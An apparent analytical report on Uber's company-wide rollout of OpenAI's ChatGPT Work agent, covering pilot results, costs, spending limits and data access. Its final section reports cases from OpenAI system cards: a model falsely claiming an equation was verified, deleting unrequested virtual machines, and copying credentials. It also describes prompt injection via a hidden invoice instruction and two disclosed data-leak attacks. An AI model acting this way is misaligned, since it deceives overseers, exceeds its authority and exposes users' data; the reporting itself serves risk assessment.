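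It is unclear what the times include. The two weeks for checking web pages could be two weeks of someone's work, or an afternoon of work and nine days of waiting for replies. An agent that removes the waiting is still useful because the pages go live sooner, but it does not free two weeks of anyone's time. The "after" figures are also ambiguous. Ten minutes for a pacing report, which normally compares results so far with the plan, could be the time the agent runs or the time until a finance manager has checked the report and is willing to sign it.

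In *Uber Agentic Pods*, Shah (2026) interprets the capital allocation task as dividing money for things like driver promotions and marketing among cities. Fifteen hours for 150 cities is six minutes per city, while thirty minutes is twelve seconds, too little for a person to consider each one. So either the half hour excludes human review, or people now look only at the unusual cases, or the agent's proposals go through largely unread. Reviewing only the unusual cases could be sensible, but Uber has not said which explanation applies.

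Naga also did not publish error rates for the old process or the agent. The old process surely had mistakes, and the agent may make fewer. It may also make different ones, for example by applying one wrong assumption to all 150 cities. The colleagues who tried the agents on days 6 to 9 must have formed a view of this, and their findings would be more useful than the times. Uber knows how to collect such evidence. Malkani said in 2025 that the company ran controlled experiments comparing work done with and without AI.

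The choice of workflows also limits how far the results apply to office work in general. Each pod looked for large, repetitive tasks with plenty of data, where an agent is most likely to succeed. Uber has not explained how it chose the 16 functions, and it published results for only four pieces of work. Naga presumably picked the most impressive ones. The other pods may have saved little time or built something that nobody uses now.

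Whether an agent saves more time than it took to build also depends on how often people do the work. If a pod had two engineers, it took about 160 hours of their time, plus the time of the expert and the testers. The capital allocation agent saves 14.5 hours per run. If Uber runs the process every week, the agent saves 754 hours a year and makes up for the engineers' time in less than three months. If Uber runs it once a quarter, the agent saves 58 hours a year and takes almost three years to do so, by which point someone will probably have had to repair it. Naga did not say how often Uber runs the process. The time savings also don't show whether heavy spending on AI leads to better products, a question Uber's chief operating officer had raised in May.

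### Thirty engineers, sixteen pods

According to the July post, there were about 30 engineers in total and 16 pods. Press reports in October disagreed about what the number 30 referred to. UA.News was consistent with the post, reporting that 30 engineers worked with teams in various departments, but Pplware wrote that Uber had created 30 "AI pods", and Infobae described groups of 30 engineers.

The error is easy to make, because 30 engineers each paired with one expert would form 30 pods. With 16 pods, either most had two engineers or some engineers had not yet had their turn when Naga wrote. Uber may have run more pods between July and October, but a total of exactly 30, matching the number of engineers, would be quite a coincidence.

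The pods were separate from the ChatGPT Work pilot, although Infobae discusses them under its heading on the pilot. The pilot gave employees a finished product to use as they liked, while the pods had a few dozen engineers building agents for particular jobs. The dates also suggest that the two were separate. State of AI reported on the post on 7 July, with 16 pods already complete, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work two days later. UA.News also treats the pods as earlier work. Even if Uber had an early version of the product by then, nobody at Uber or OpenAI has said that a pod used it.

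The models and products that the pods used are unknown. Naga's post, as the podcast host read it out, does not name a model, product or supplier. Shah says that the pods built their agents with Google's Vertex AI and OpenAI's APIs, but gives no source for this. That is possible, because Uber's engineers had access to models from several suppliers and to open models that Uber ran itself, but the pods could just as plausibly have used Claude or one of those open models.

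The pods' times are therefore poor evidence for what ChatGPT Work will do at Uber. A finance employee who opens the agent today has no engineer to tell her which database holds the right figures, and colleagues don't spend four days testing the result before it goes into use. She may get some expert help later. Naga wrote in July that Uber was forming a dedicated team to continue the pods' work, but he did not say how large it would be or which departments it would visit first.

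## What does OpenAI gain, and what have other large employers done?

Uber's payments are probably a small part of what OpenAI gains from the rollout. The price is secret, but data from Ramp, an American company that issues corporate cards and manages expenses, give a rough idea of the scale. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, reports that Ramp's median business customer spent $16.32 per employee on AI in October, while firms in the top 10% spent $801. For 33,000 employees over a year, that comes to:

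33,000 × $16.32 × 12 ≈ $6.5 million

33,000 × $801 × 12 ≈ $317 million

The larger sum would have to cover all of Uber's AI suppliers, and it is still only about 0.6% of OpenAI's annualised revenue, which is the current pace of sales projected over twelve months. That stood at about $50 billion at the end of September, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026), a Chinese summary of American press reports. (The top 1% of Ramp's customers spend about $10,200 per employee per month. At that rate Uber's bill would be $4 billion a year, which is hard to believe.)

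### Revenue that grows with use

OpenAI hopes customers will spend more over time. Its finance chief, Friar (2026), writes in *The Work Now Within Reach* that subscriptions and usage-based products let customers increase their spending as they find more value. Friar cites a study of people on individual ChatGPT plans. Six months after signing up, they sent roughly 50% more messages a day than in their first month and had tried about twice as many kinds of task. Uber's employees may behave differently, because they received an account rather than choosing to sign up as the people in the study did. If Uber pays a flat fee, heavier use would raise OpenAI's costs without raising its income, at least until the contract comes up for renewal.

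OpenAI can also easily sell its next product to a company that already has ChatGPT Enterprise. In September it introduced "dots", personal agents that are always on and act without waiting for a request. Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) reports that dots are on by default in ChatGPT Enterprise, at no extra cost to those customers until 13 January 2027. By then some employees will presumably rely on them, and their employers will have to decide whether to pay. Uber has not said whether it left them on.

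None of this guarantees a profit. OpenAI's operating loss in the third quarter was $10.9 billion, more than its revenue of $10 billion.

### A customer outside engineering

Uber may be worth more to OpenAI as an example. Infobae calls the addition of a company this size a weighty signal to other large companies considering similar agents. OpenAI needs such examples because businesses still buy AI mainly for their programmers. Kharazian found that in October, engineering teams accounted for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department, and customer service for 13.3%. All other departments made up less than 15%, including the finance, marketing and operations staff OpenAI is targeting with ChatGPT Work. A well-known company that gives the agent to all of these people helps OpenAI's sales staff, even before anyone knows whether the agent saves time.

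The Uber rollout may also help OpenAI with investors. OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion that autumn and had put off its stock market listing until 2027 (The Straits Times, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, 2026). On 4 November Brockman said annualised revenue from business customers had doubled in the third quarter, and he credited the GPT-5.6 Sol model and ChatGPT Work in particular (Exame, *Após semestre difícil, OpenAI vê receita anualizada crescer 70%, diz Brockman*, 2026).

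A week later, Friar gave a different explanation, attributing the growth to coding, cybersecurity products and assistants such as dots (东方财富网, *OpenAI三季度营收环比增近50%至100亿美元 企业业务单季翻倍*, 2026). Dots can hardly have contributed much, since OpenAI introduced them about a day before the quarter ended. Brockman also called the business side the larger part of revenue, while Friar put it at about half. Neither gave a revenue figure for ChatGPT Work, so its share of the growth is unknown.

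### How many people use ChatGPT Work

OpenAI's latest figure, given at its developer conference in late September, is more than 35 million weekly users for ChatGPT Work and Codex combined, according to 新浪网's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026). The figure isn't split by product, so people who use the agent for office tasks could make up most of it or a modest fraction. It also includes people with personal accounts. Uber's 30,000 employees would add less than 0.1% to the total, even if all of them used the agent each week.

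OpenAI counted 2.5 million business customers in September, up from the "over 1 million" it reported in February. A business in this count can be a two-person shop or a company like Uber, so the number of paying business users would be more informative. That number was above 9 million in February, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). The newer total of more than 100 million paying users, from December, combines businesses and consumers, so it does not update the 9 million figure. OpenAI's plan to merge Chat and Work will make it even harder to tell who uses the agent.

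### OpenAI's share of the business market

Anthropic is ahead of OpenAI on the best current evidence. In October 2026, 44.8% of the businesses in Ramp's data paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was third at 6.3%, up 2.2 percentage points in a month. Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026) notes that OpenAI's share was the same as a year earlier, while Anthropic's had risen from 16.6%. OpenAI has done a little better recently, with its customers' spending on tokens growing by 2.1% in October, compared with 0.5% for Anthropic's.

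Ramp's data are least informative about employers of Uber's size. They count companies, so a ten-person firm with one subscription weighs as much as a firm with thousands of accounts. They also lean towards technology companies and leave out large enterprises that manage their expenses with other suppliers (Сизов, 2026, *OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед бізнес-користувачів*).

Anthropic also leads in revenue, with about $17 billion in the third quarter compared with OpenAI's $10 billion. The real gap is smaller, because Anthropic counts the full value of sales that cloud companies make on its behalf, while OpenAI counts only its share of some such sales.

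Microsoft's and Google's positions are harder to judge, because many companies get Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini as part of a larger software bill, which Ramp may well not recognise as a payment for AI. *OpenAI Unveils ChatGPT Work, GPT-5.6 To Expand Enterprise AI Push* (Shrivastav, 2026) described the agent at its launch as a competitor to both assistants. OpenAI also relies on its rivals' products, because companies keep files the agent needs in them. The plugins that OpenAI promoted in July connect to Microsoft's Teams and SharePoint and to Google Drive. Uber already uses Google's office applications, so Google could add its own agent to an existing contract.

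### Uber's other suppliers

Uber has not committed to OpenAI alone. Its engineers continue to use Codex and Minion and were still using Claude Code in August, while other departments have used Cortana and Salesforce's email agent. Futuriom reports that an Uber technology team replaced an expensive outside tool for internal administration with an application it built on Google's AppSheet and Workspace. Uber is evidently willing to leave a supplier that charges too much.

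Businesses commonly use more than one AI supplier. In Ramp's October data, 56.8% of businesses paid for some AI product, 44.8% paid Anthropic, and 40.6% paid OpenAI. At least 28.6% must therefore have paid both (44.8 + 40.6 − 56.8), which is about half of those that paid for AI.

Uber could drop OpenAI more easily for some products than for others. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports an October survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. Among those whose company had replaced the model inside a working AI system in the past year, 70% said the change took at least a few weeks of extra engineering, and only 13% said it took almost none. For 45%, either the new model performed worse and the company had to rework the application, or the company went back to the old model. Uber could expect similar problems if it moved its driver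 assistant to another supplier's models.

ChatGPT Work is different because OpenAI changes the model and adapts the harness. But if Uber switched to a competing agent, it would change both. Ben Kus, chief technology officer of the file-storage company Box, told Marshall that the harness affects results more than the choice among leading models does. Uber would therefore have to test its skills again in the new product. The written instructions in a skill are easy to copy, but staff would probably have to rebuild their scheduled tasks and any Sites that OpenAI hosts, and that work grows with every month of use. In May, Signal IA's newsletter *OpenAI's B2B push* (2026) was already describing OpenAI's deals with Uber and other companies as a way to lock customers in.

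The contracts themselves may do less to lock customers in. Ramp Economics Lab's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3* reports, from conversations with businesses that had signed or seen such deals, that the contracts are "not particularly restrictive" and that customers have the stronger bargaining position. This evidence is second-hand, and Ramp has an interest in the matter because, according to PYMNTS's *Stripe and Ramp Are Betting on AI Traffic Controllers* (2026), it is betting that companies will spread their work over several suppliers' models. Still, the claim is plausible when prices are falling and several good agents are on sale. Uber's bargaining position is probably strongest in programming, where its engineers know more than one product well. In office work, it will weaken as staff build more on ChatGPT Work.

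### What other employers have done

OpenAI has named other large customers for its agents, often with little detail. In February it listed HP, Intuit, Oracle, State Farm and Thermo Fisher alongside Uber as the first companies to adopt Frontier. Outsiders cannot check the results it published that day because OpenAI did not name the companies they came from. One was a manufacturer that cut a production-planning job from six weeks to one day. Samsung's deployment of ChatGPT and Codex involves products closer to those in Uber's.

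The cases below differ in kind as well as size, and only OpenAI's own resembles Uber's in covering the whole company.

| Employer | Product | Date | Who is involved | Access or use | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | ChatGPT Work | October 2026 | More than 30,000 employees | Access | None yet for the full rollout |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT Work and Codex | July 2026 | Nearly 100% of its teams | Use | Faster coding and more experiments in research |
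| State Farm | Frontier | February 2026 | "Thousands" of employees and insurance agents | Planned access | None in OpenAI's announcement |
| Singular Bank | An internal assistant that runs on ChatGPT and Codex | May 2026 | Bankers | Use | 60 to 90 minutes saved per banker per day |
| Klarna | A customer service chatbot | Before 2026 | Customer service staff | Use | The work of 700 employees, but Klarna later rehired |

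Like most such announcements, Uber's gives the number of people with access but no results yet. The rollout is unusual because Uber gave a general-purpose agent to every department at once, when most companies' AI spending still goes to engineering. Thousands of Uber's engineers already used agents and could help their colleagues, an advantage few ordinary employers have.

OpenAI has more experience of this kind than any customer, and it reports use as well as access. Friar writes that in August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. Uber should not expect to match that ratio, because OpenAI's researchers write a lot of code, know the product very well and work for the company that sells it.

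Singular Bank's saving of 60 to 90 minutes, or 12.5% to 19% of an eight-hour day, is the most impressive figure in the table. But it comes from OpenAI's blog, and the bank's assistant prepares meetings and analyses portfolios for people who all do much the same job. That makes it closer to what Uber's Agentic Pods built than to a general agent for 30,000 people with very different jobs.

Agents that work unattended still seem to be rare across companies. Freedom Bunker reports that Ramp's economists compared the days on which businesses use AI with the days on which they use their corporate cards. If agents ran around the clock, Sunday's share of the week's tokens would approach one seventh, or 14.3%. It was 9.8% at the end of 2025 and 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, slightly below Sunday's 6.5% share of card transactions. The economists concluded that employees start and supervise most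 AI use during working hours. The low share is stronger evidence than the fall since 2025, because the share would also fall if more people with ordinary office hours began to use AI. Uber's rollout fits this pattern, since it gives employees an agent and lets them decide how to use it.

Klarna, a company that lets shoppers pay later, is the best-known employer to retreat from replacing staff with AI. It laid off customer service staff and said its chatbot could do the work of 700 people, but began hiring for customer service again a year later, according to Customer Experience Dive. It wanted an "Uber type" workforce, presumably meaning people who choose their own hours as Uber's drivers do. Klarna kept the chatbot, so it had misjudged how many people the chatbot could replace, but perhaps not whether it was useful.

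If Uber's rollout failed, the failure would probably be less visible than Klarna's. Klarna's chatbot dealt with customers, who complain when they get bad answers, whereas an office worker who finds ChatGPT Work unhelpful can just stop using it. Companies have little reason to announce this, so disappointing rollouts are probably underreported.

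## What does the rollout cost, and how can Uber limit the bill?

Uber and OpenAI have not published a price. Based on Ramp's figures for other businesses, the annual cost could be anywhere from a few million dollars to a few hundred million. Uber may not know the final figure yet either, because an agent's cost depends mainly on how much work employees give it, and Uber lets them decide that. Most office software costs a fixed amount per employee, so a company can calculate the bill from the number of accounts.

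Uber has already badly underestimated its AI costs once. It used up its 2026 AI budget within about four months, largely because of programming agents, and then had to learn how to run them more cheaply.

### Why a long task costs more than a question

At each step, the agent's harness sends the model the whole conversation so far, including files and tool results. In a task with 60 steps, the customer may pay for the earliest material 60 times. Suppliers reduce this cost by caching, or storing, text the model has already processed and charging less to reuse it.

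The dashboard of late deliveries described earlier can serve as an illustration, again with invented quantities. Suppose the agent makes 60 requests to the model, with an average of 80,000 tokens of input each, and 90% of the input comes from the cache. Each request produces 500 tokens of output. OpenAI's list rates for GPT-6.1 Sol, the default model at Uber's rollout, give this bill:

| | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
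|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 480,000 | $2.00 | $0.96 |
| Cached input | 4,320,000 | $0.10 | $0.43 |
| Output | 30,000 | $10.00 | $0.30 |
| Total | 4,830,000 | | $1.69 |

A chat question with 2,000 tokens of input and 500 of output would cost about 0.9 cents at the same rates. The dashboard uses about 1,900 times as many tokens and costs almost 190 times as much.

$1.69 is still very little for a job that might take an analyst an afternoon. But the cost can vary widely with choices that aren't visible in the finished dashboard, which makes budgeting difficult. With the same number of tokens, the job would cost $0.11 on the small GPT-6 Luna model and $10.62 on GPT-6 Astra. Fast mode doubles the price of GPT-6.1 Sol, and Ultrafast mode multiplies it by six. Without caching, the standard price would be $9.90. Web searches cost a cent each, plus the cost of the tokens they bring in, and a scheduled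 task adds the same charge every Monday, even if nobody reads the result.

Falling model costs may not reduce Uber's bill much. Angelo (2026), in *Uber burned through its entire 2026 AI budget in four months*, cites a study in which the research firm Gartner expects the cost of running highly sophisticated models to fall 90% from 2025 to 2030. Gartner still doesn't expect AI to get cheaper for businesses, because agents use far more tokens per task and suppliers will keep part of the saving.

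### How OpenAI charges large companies

OpenAI sells ChatGPT Enterprise under two billing systems, and Uber has not said which one it uses. With credit billing, a company buys a shared pool of credits for its staff. A chat message to GPT-6 Sol costs 10 credits regardless of how much reasoning the user requests, while ChatGPT Work uses credits according to the number of tokens. With dollar billing, OpenAI also charges for chat by the token, including Instant answers, which cost no credits under credit billing.

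OpenAI's credit rate card lists GPT-6.1 Sol at 50 credits per million tokens of new input. The same tokens cost $2 at list price, so a credit is worth about four cents. A typical Codex task on this model uses 2 to 15 credits, or 8 to 60 cents, so the invented dashboard is a fairly heavy task. These conversions are only a guide, because rates and discounts vary by contract.

OpenAI also charges for the accounts themselves. Standard seats include a baseline amount of use, and companies can buy credits for use beyond it, according to OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Enterprise?* The fee per seat is not public. OpenAI does publish prices for its Business plan, which Uber can't buy because it is for teams of up to 200. With annual billing, a standard seat on that plan costs $20 a month and a premium one costs $100. At those prices, accounts for 30,000 people would cost $7.2 million a year for standard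 seats or $36 million for premium ones, though a customer of Uber's size would expect a discount.

OpenAI puts the average cost of Codex at roughly $100 to $200 per developer per month. If all 30,000 employees used ChatGPT Work that heavily, the bill would be $36 million to $72 million a year. Most office staff will probably use it much less, at least at first, since Codex users chose an agent for their main task.

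### The limits administrators can set

A company that changes no settings has little protection against a large bill. Enterprise seats have no individual usage caps by default, according to OpenAI's *Flexible pricing for the Enterprise, Edu, and Business plans*. When the shared credits run out, staff can keep using the service, and OpenAI may bill the company for the extra usage.

Administrators can change this with controls that OpenAI introduced three weeks before it launched ChatGPT Work. According to OpenAI's *New usage analytics and updated spend controls for enterprises* (2026), they can see spending by user, product and model, and set three levels of monthly limit:

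- a default for everyone in the workspace
- a different limit for a group, such as finance
- an exception for one person

An individual limit overrides a group limit, which overrides the workspace default. A person in several groups gets the highest of those groups' limits. Suppose the default is 5,000 credits, the finance group's limit is 7,000 and a planning group's limit is 8,000. An analyst in both groups can use 8,000 credits, unless an administrator has set an individual limit for her.

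If she needs more, she can send a request that explains the work. The administrator can approve a permanent increase or one that expires at the end of the period. According to OpenAI's *Manage usage limits and overages in ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu*, a company can also let group managers decide these requests. That seems sensible for Uber, because a central administrator is unlikely to know whether a pricing analysis in Denver is worth another $50.

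The "No limit" setting has two meanings, which could easily confuse someone. For a group, it means that members fall back to the workspace default, but for the company's spending beyond its credit pool, it means there is no cap. Spending alerts send a notification but don't stop any spending, and a task that starts just under a limit can finish slightly over it.

Individual limits also do little to control the total. With a default of $100 a month, 30,000 employees could spend $3 million a month without anyone exceeding their limit. Under dollar billing, administrators can set a separate monthly budget for the whole company, but OpenAI sets none by default. A $1 million budget would stop the spending much sooner, but the features it covers may then pause for everyone, including an accountant who has barely used the agent and needs it on the last day of the month.

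### How Uber used up its AI budget

In early 2026 Uber encouraged its engineers to use AI, particularly Anthropic's Claude Code, as much as possible. Fortune (2026) reports that Uber had leaderboards ranking software engineers by their usage, while Angelo describes a leaderboard of teams, so Uber may have had both. Either way, engineers could improve their ranking by using an expensive model for a job that a cheap one could do.

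In April, Naga said that Uber had already used up its AI budget for the full year. *Uber CTO Shows How Claude Code Can Blow Up AI Budgets* (Bratton, 2026) quotes him as saying, "I'm back to the drawing board." News outlets have since described the budget differently. Angelo calls it the budget for AI coding tools, others narrow it to Claude Code, and Axios calls it the IT budget and says it was gone in the first quarter. Calling it the IT budget is almost certainly wrong, since an IT budget also has to cover computers, networks and ordinary software.

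Uber has not published the amount, but its twelve-month budget ran out after four months, which implies average spending at three times the planned rate. Uber later reported that its total AI spending had been relatively stable since April. If coding spending also stayed stable, Uber will have spent about three times the original budget by the end of 2026, and probably somewhat more, because spending was still rising in the early months.

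In May, Uber's chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, publicly questioned the value of the spending. In June, Lung reported in *Uber caps staff use of AI coding tools after blowing its budget* that Uber had limited employees to $1,500 a month for each AI coding tool. An engineer who spent the full amount on Cursor could still spend $1,500 on Claude Code. Employees could follow their spending on a dashboard and ask permission to exceed the cap.

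The cap was at least seven times OpenAI's average for a Codex user, so it probably affected only a minority of very heavy users. If 5,000 engineers each reached it in one tool every month, Uber would pay $90 million a year. That is about 2.4% of its annual research and development spending at the rate of the first quarter of 2026, when it spent $951 million.

In early August, Naga said the era of "tokenmaxxing" was ending. Stanciuc (2026), in *Uber's tech chief says the AI 'tokenmaxxing' era is ending*, defines the term as spending ever more on AI tokens on the assumption that more use automatically brings more value. Other companies also reconsidered their AI spending. The software company Atlassian began giving its engineers AI budgets, and Microsoft reportedly cancelled most of its direct Claude Code licences and moved engineers to its own GitHub Copilot.

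Uber's October rollout came only eleven weeks after Naga's remark, and *Uber gives more than 30,000 staff OpenAI's ChatGPT Work agent* (Constantin, 2026) also contrasts the two. They are compatible, because Naga objected to treating token use as a goal in itself, and a company can give everyone an agent without rewarding the people who use it most. Whether Uber has avoided making token use a goal will depend partly on what it counts when it reviews the rollout.

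### Does the cap cover ChatGPT Work?

Uber's spokesperson told Lung that the caps applied only to agentic coding software. ChatGPT Work did not exist yet, and Uber has not announced a limit for it since. Uber probably has one, given what happened in the spring and how easily an administrator can set a limit, but it could be anything from a few dollars a month to the same $1,500.

The coding caps seem to have changed over the summer. In late August Medisetty described a single spending tier for all of an engineer's interactive coding tools, instead of a budget for each tool. Agents that run unattended had separate tiers. Engineers got a Slack message at 50%, 80% and 100% of their expected spending and needed a manager's approval to move up a tier. Medisetty presented this as a way to avoid strict caps. The post does not give the amount, but unless Uber raised it, the new system is less generous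 than the June one for anyone who uses several tools. Spending tiers were still part of Uber's approach on 1 December, when Medisetty discussed them in Software Engineering Daily's *Uber’s Approach to Running a Software Factory* (2026).

Uber could find it hard to treat coding and other work separately, because OpenAI counts Codex and ChatGPT Work against the same allowance and credits. If Uber sets a limit in ChatGPT Enterprise for an engineer's use of Codex, her presentations and meeting notes will probably count towards it too.

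### Uber's cost equation

Medisetty divides the AI bill into six terms that multiply:

total spending = users × sessions per user × turns per session × requests per turn × tokens per request × price per token

A session is one piece of work with the agent. A turn starts when the user sends a message and includes everything the agent does before it replies. Within a turn, the agent may make many requests to the model. Because the terms multiply, cutting three of them by 20% each reduces the bill by almost half (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512).

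Uber wants the first two terms to grow, since they show that people are using the agents. It has tried to shrink the others.

Uber cannot change a supplier's price per token, but it can choose which models to use. For uReview, an agent that checks every pull request, engineers tested models on real pull requests with known bugs. They compared the number of bugs found, the number of false alarms and the cost per review. They then switched models, which improved accuracy and reduced the cost. Uber also uses cheaper models for subagents, which a main agent starts for small, well-defined jobs. The main agent uses a stronger model to divide up the work and judge the results. Naga has named experiments with open-weight models, which companies can run themselves, as another source of savings.

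Uber limits its bill partly by reducing the tokens used per request. Its coding tools condense a conversation when it reaches 400,000 tokens, although some models can take in a million. Later requests then cost less because the session continues from a shorter version, but details from early in the session may be lost. Uber also set the default reasoning effort to medium, because the model's reasoning counts as output, and suppliers charge several times more for output than for input.

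Longer caching helped for a more mundane reason, which is that engineers take breaks. Anthropic offers to keep text in the cache for five minutes or for an hour. Storing it costs 1.25 times the normal input price for five minutes and twice the normal price for an hour, while reading it back costs a tenth of the normal price. Suppose an engineer sends five messages about the same long document. The table gives the cost of the document as a multiple of its normal input price, ignoring everything else in the conversation:

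| Time between messages | Five-minute cache | One-hour cache |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 1.25 + 4 × 0.1 = 1.65 | 2 + 4 × 0.1 = 2.4 |
| 10 minutes | 5 × 1.25 = 6.25 | 2 + 4 × 0.1 = 2.4 |

When an engineer takes ten-minute breaks, the five-minute cache expires each time, and there is another charge to store the document again. Uber therefore moved its engineers' sessions to the one-hour cache. It left subagents on the five-minute cache because they finish quickly, so the longer one would cost more without any benefit.

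**Preloaded tools.** An agent needs a description of each tool it can use. Uber found that descriptions of more than 100 installed tools added 50,000 to 70,000 tokens to the start of a session, and the harness resent them with every turn. Over 60 requests, 60,000 tokens of descriptions add up to 3.6 million. Uber's agents now search a catalogue and load a tool only when they need it, or call it with a typed command that requires no description in advance.

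**Requests per turn.** A database query can take several requests if the model submits it, checks more than once whether it has finished, and then reads the result. Uber lets the agent write a short script that waits for the query to finish and returns only a summary. In a test with five queries, this cut token use by 55% for the simplest query, and from 1.4 million tokens to 900 for 50 rows of a very wide table. The second saving applies only when a summary is enough, because a model that needs the rows themselves must still use tokens to read them. The map of Uber's data described earlier also saves requests.

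Uber also shows engineers what they spend. They see a running total while they work, and a dashboard checks for 16 wasteful habits. One example in Medisetty's post shows $4,162 spent over 433 sessions, or $9.61 per session, and suggests that $1,214 of it was avoidable. That is 29% of the spending, even though 95% of the account's cache lookups already succeeded, so there may be a lot left to save.

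### How much Uber saved

Uber kept its total AI spending relatively stable from April, even though weekly users had grown sevenfold and requests 9.4-fold since February. (Axios says that users "more than quadrupled", which is consistent with sevenfold growth but may refer to a different count.) To separate its own savings from the effect of new models, Uber also tracked costs for a single model over time. The cost per 1,000 requests fell by almost 34% from its April peak, and the cost per session fell by 52% from its June peak.

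These savings are substantial, and holding the model fixed was the right way to measure them. But both percentages start from a peak, which makes the fall look as large as possible. The record of session costs begins only at the end of May, so nobody outside Uber can tell whether sessions cost less in August than in February. Software was also starting a growing share of sessions without a human. If those sessions were shorter, the average cost would fall even if an engineer's typical session cost the same as before.

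The 34% fall in cost per request can also explain the stable total only if requests grew by no more than about 52% after April (1 ÷ 0.66 = 1.52). If requests doubled between April and August, for example, the average cost per request must have halved. Cheaper models presumably account for the rest of the fall, and the fixed-model measure excludes them by design.

Medisetty writes that Uber maintained or improved output quality at the same time. The evidence in the post is the test of uReview, a single agent whose work is unusually easy to measure. The claim may well hold for Uber's other agents, but Uber has not published comparable results for them.

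Uber has much less control over the middle of the equation in ChatGPT Work, because OpenAI runs the harness and decides how long to cache text, when to condense a conversation and how to load tool descriptions. Uber can still choose which models and plugins to allow, write skills that keep the agent from searching in the wrong places, and teach people to use ordinary chat for simple questions. It can also set spending limits, which don't make each task cheaper but do limit the total bill in a month of heavy use.

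### An example with 30,000 employees

How much the yearly bill grows will depend heavily on how many employees become heavy users. The following inputs are invented, apart from OpenAI's list rates:

- Every task costs $1.70, about the same as the dashboard.
- A light user gives the agent 5 tasks a month, which cost $8.50.
- A heavy user gives it 100 tasks a month, some of them scheduled, which cost $170.

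The yearly bill for usage, without any seat fees, is:

12 × (heavy users × $170 + light users × $8.50)

With 5% heavy users, that is 12 × (1,500 × $170 + 28,500 × $8.50), or about $6 million. The table compares this with three cases in which the share rises to 20%:

| Case | Heavy users | Light users | Yearly bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% heavy users | 1,500 | 28,500 | $6.0 million |
| 20% heavy users | 6,000 | 24,000 | $14.7 million |
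| 20%, with a limit of $100 a month per person | 6,000 | 24,000 | $9.6 million |
| 20%, with heavy users on GPT-6 Astra and no limit | 6,000 | 24,000 | $78.8 million |

For the same number of accounts, the bill more than doubles when the share of heavy users rises from 5% to 20%. Each employee who moves from light to heavy use adds $1,938 a year. Heavy users account for about half of the bill when they are 5% of users and 83% when they are 20%.

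The choice of model matters even more in this example. If the heavy users all switched to GPT-6 Astra for every task, at about $10.60 per task, the bill would rise to more than five times what it was on GPT-6.1 Sol. This is unlikely, but an administrator who leaves Astra open to everyone is relying on users not to do it.

The $100 limit saves about $5 million a year compared with unlimited use of GPT-6.1 Sol, but it stops each heavy user after about 58 tasks, roughly in the third week of the month. Uber comes out ahead if the remaining 42 tasks were worth less than $1.70 each, but loses more than it saves if each would have spared someone half an hour. Uber can't tell which is the case from the usage figures in the administrator's console.

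## What can the agent reach, what can go wrong, and who controls it?

What the agent may read, change or send depends on each employee's access rights, the settings Uber's administrators choose, and the safeguards OpenAI builds into the product. A spending limit controls only how much work employees can give the agent.

### What the agent can reach at Uber

OpenAI has named four connected applications: Google Drive, Gmail, Google Calendar and Slack. Together they probably hold much of what Uber's office staff know, including budgets, contracts, job applications and discussions about them. Uber has not published a list of the other integrations it has approved.

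Neither company has said whether the agent can reach records of trips, drivers' earnings or payroll. Employees in the pilot used the agent to analyse operational data, but they may have uploaded it as spreadsheets. Sensitive data can reach the agent without a direct connection to the system that holds it. If a payroll specialist exports salaries to a spreadsheet and saves it in Google Drive, her agent can read the file, and so can the agent of anyone she shares it with.

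The agent's reach also varies by employee. ChatGPT can access only what each user is already allowed to view, according to OpenAI's *Work smarter with your company knowledge in ChatGPT*, which describes a feature for searching a company's documents. OpenAI says it does not train its models on this data by default.

### Four ways a task can go wrong

**The agent can deliver a wrong result that looks finished.** Suppose an accountant asks for last quarter's spending on twelve suppliers, and the agent cannot open the folder for one of them. It may add up the other eleven and deliver a table without mentioning that one is missing. OpenAI tests for something similar by giving a model a task that needs a web search when the search tool is unavailable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for that model, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed to acknowledge the problem ten times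 as often as GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol was the flagship of the model family on which ChatGPT Work launched.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a case inside the company in which GPT-5.6 Sol edited a research draft to say that an equation had been "computed and verified" when its script had only inserted the expected answer.

**The agent may do more than the user meant.** A manager might ask it to clear old meetings from the team calendar, and it might also cancel a colleague's job interview. OpenAI gives a more serious example, in which a user authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three virtual machines, which are simulated computers in a data centre. When the model could not find them, it chose three others without asking and stopped the programs running on them. It later reported that unsaved work on one of them might be lost. In another case, the model searched hidden folders for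 login credentials and copied them to a second machine because the user had asked it to keep a job running.

OpenAI attributes such behaviour to eagerness to finish the task and a tendency to treat anything not explicitly forbidden as allowed. Both cases came from technical work, but office staff will probably give looser instructions than programmers do.

**Disclosure to the wrong people.** A recruiter asks the agent for a hiring update to post in her department's Slack channel. The agent includes a figure from a spreadsheet of salary offers that most of the channel may not open, and she approves the message without noticing the figure. The figure is disclosed even though nobody attacked the system and the agent used only files that she had permission to read.

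In a **prompt injection** attack, a supplier's invoice might contain hidden text telling any agent that reads it to attach other suppliers' contracts to its reply. A person would ignore or report the instruction. But a language model receives the user's request and the invoice as one sequence of tokens, so it has to learn in training which instructions to follow, and it sometimes follows the wrong ones.

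Researchers demonstrated the problem in two products in 2025. In June, the security company Aim Security disclosed that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak company data without the recipient clicking on anything. In September, Radware disclosed a similar weakness in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when connected to Gmail. The data left from OpenAI's servers, so the customer's own network defences could not detect it. Microsoft and OpenAI fixed the weaknesses before the researchers published them.

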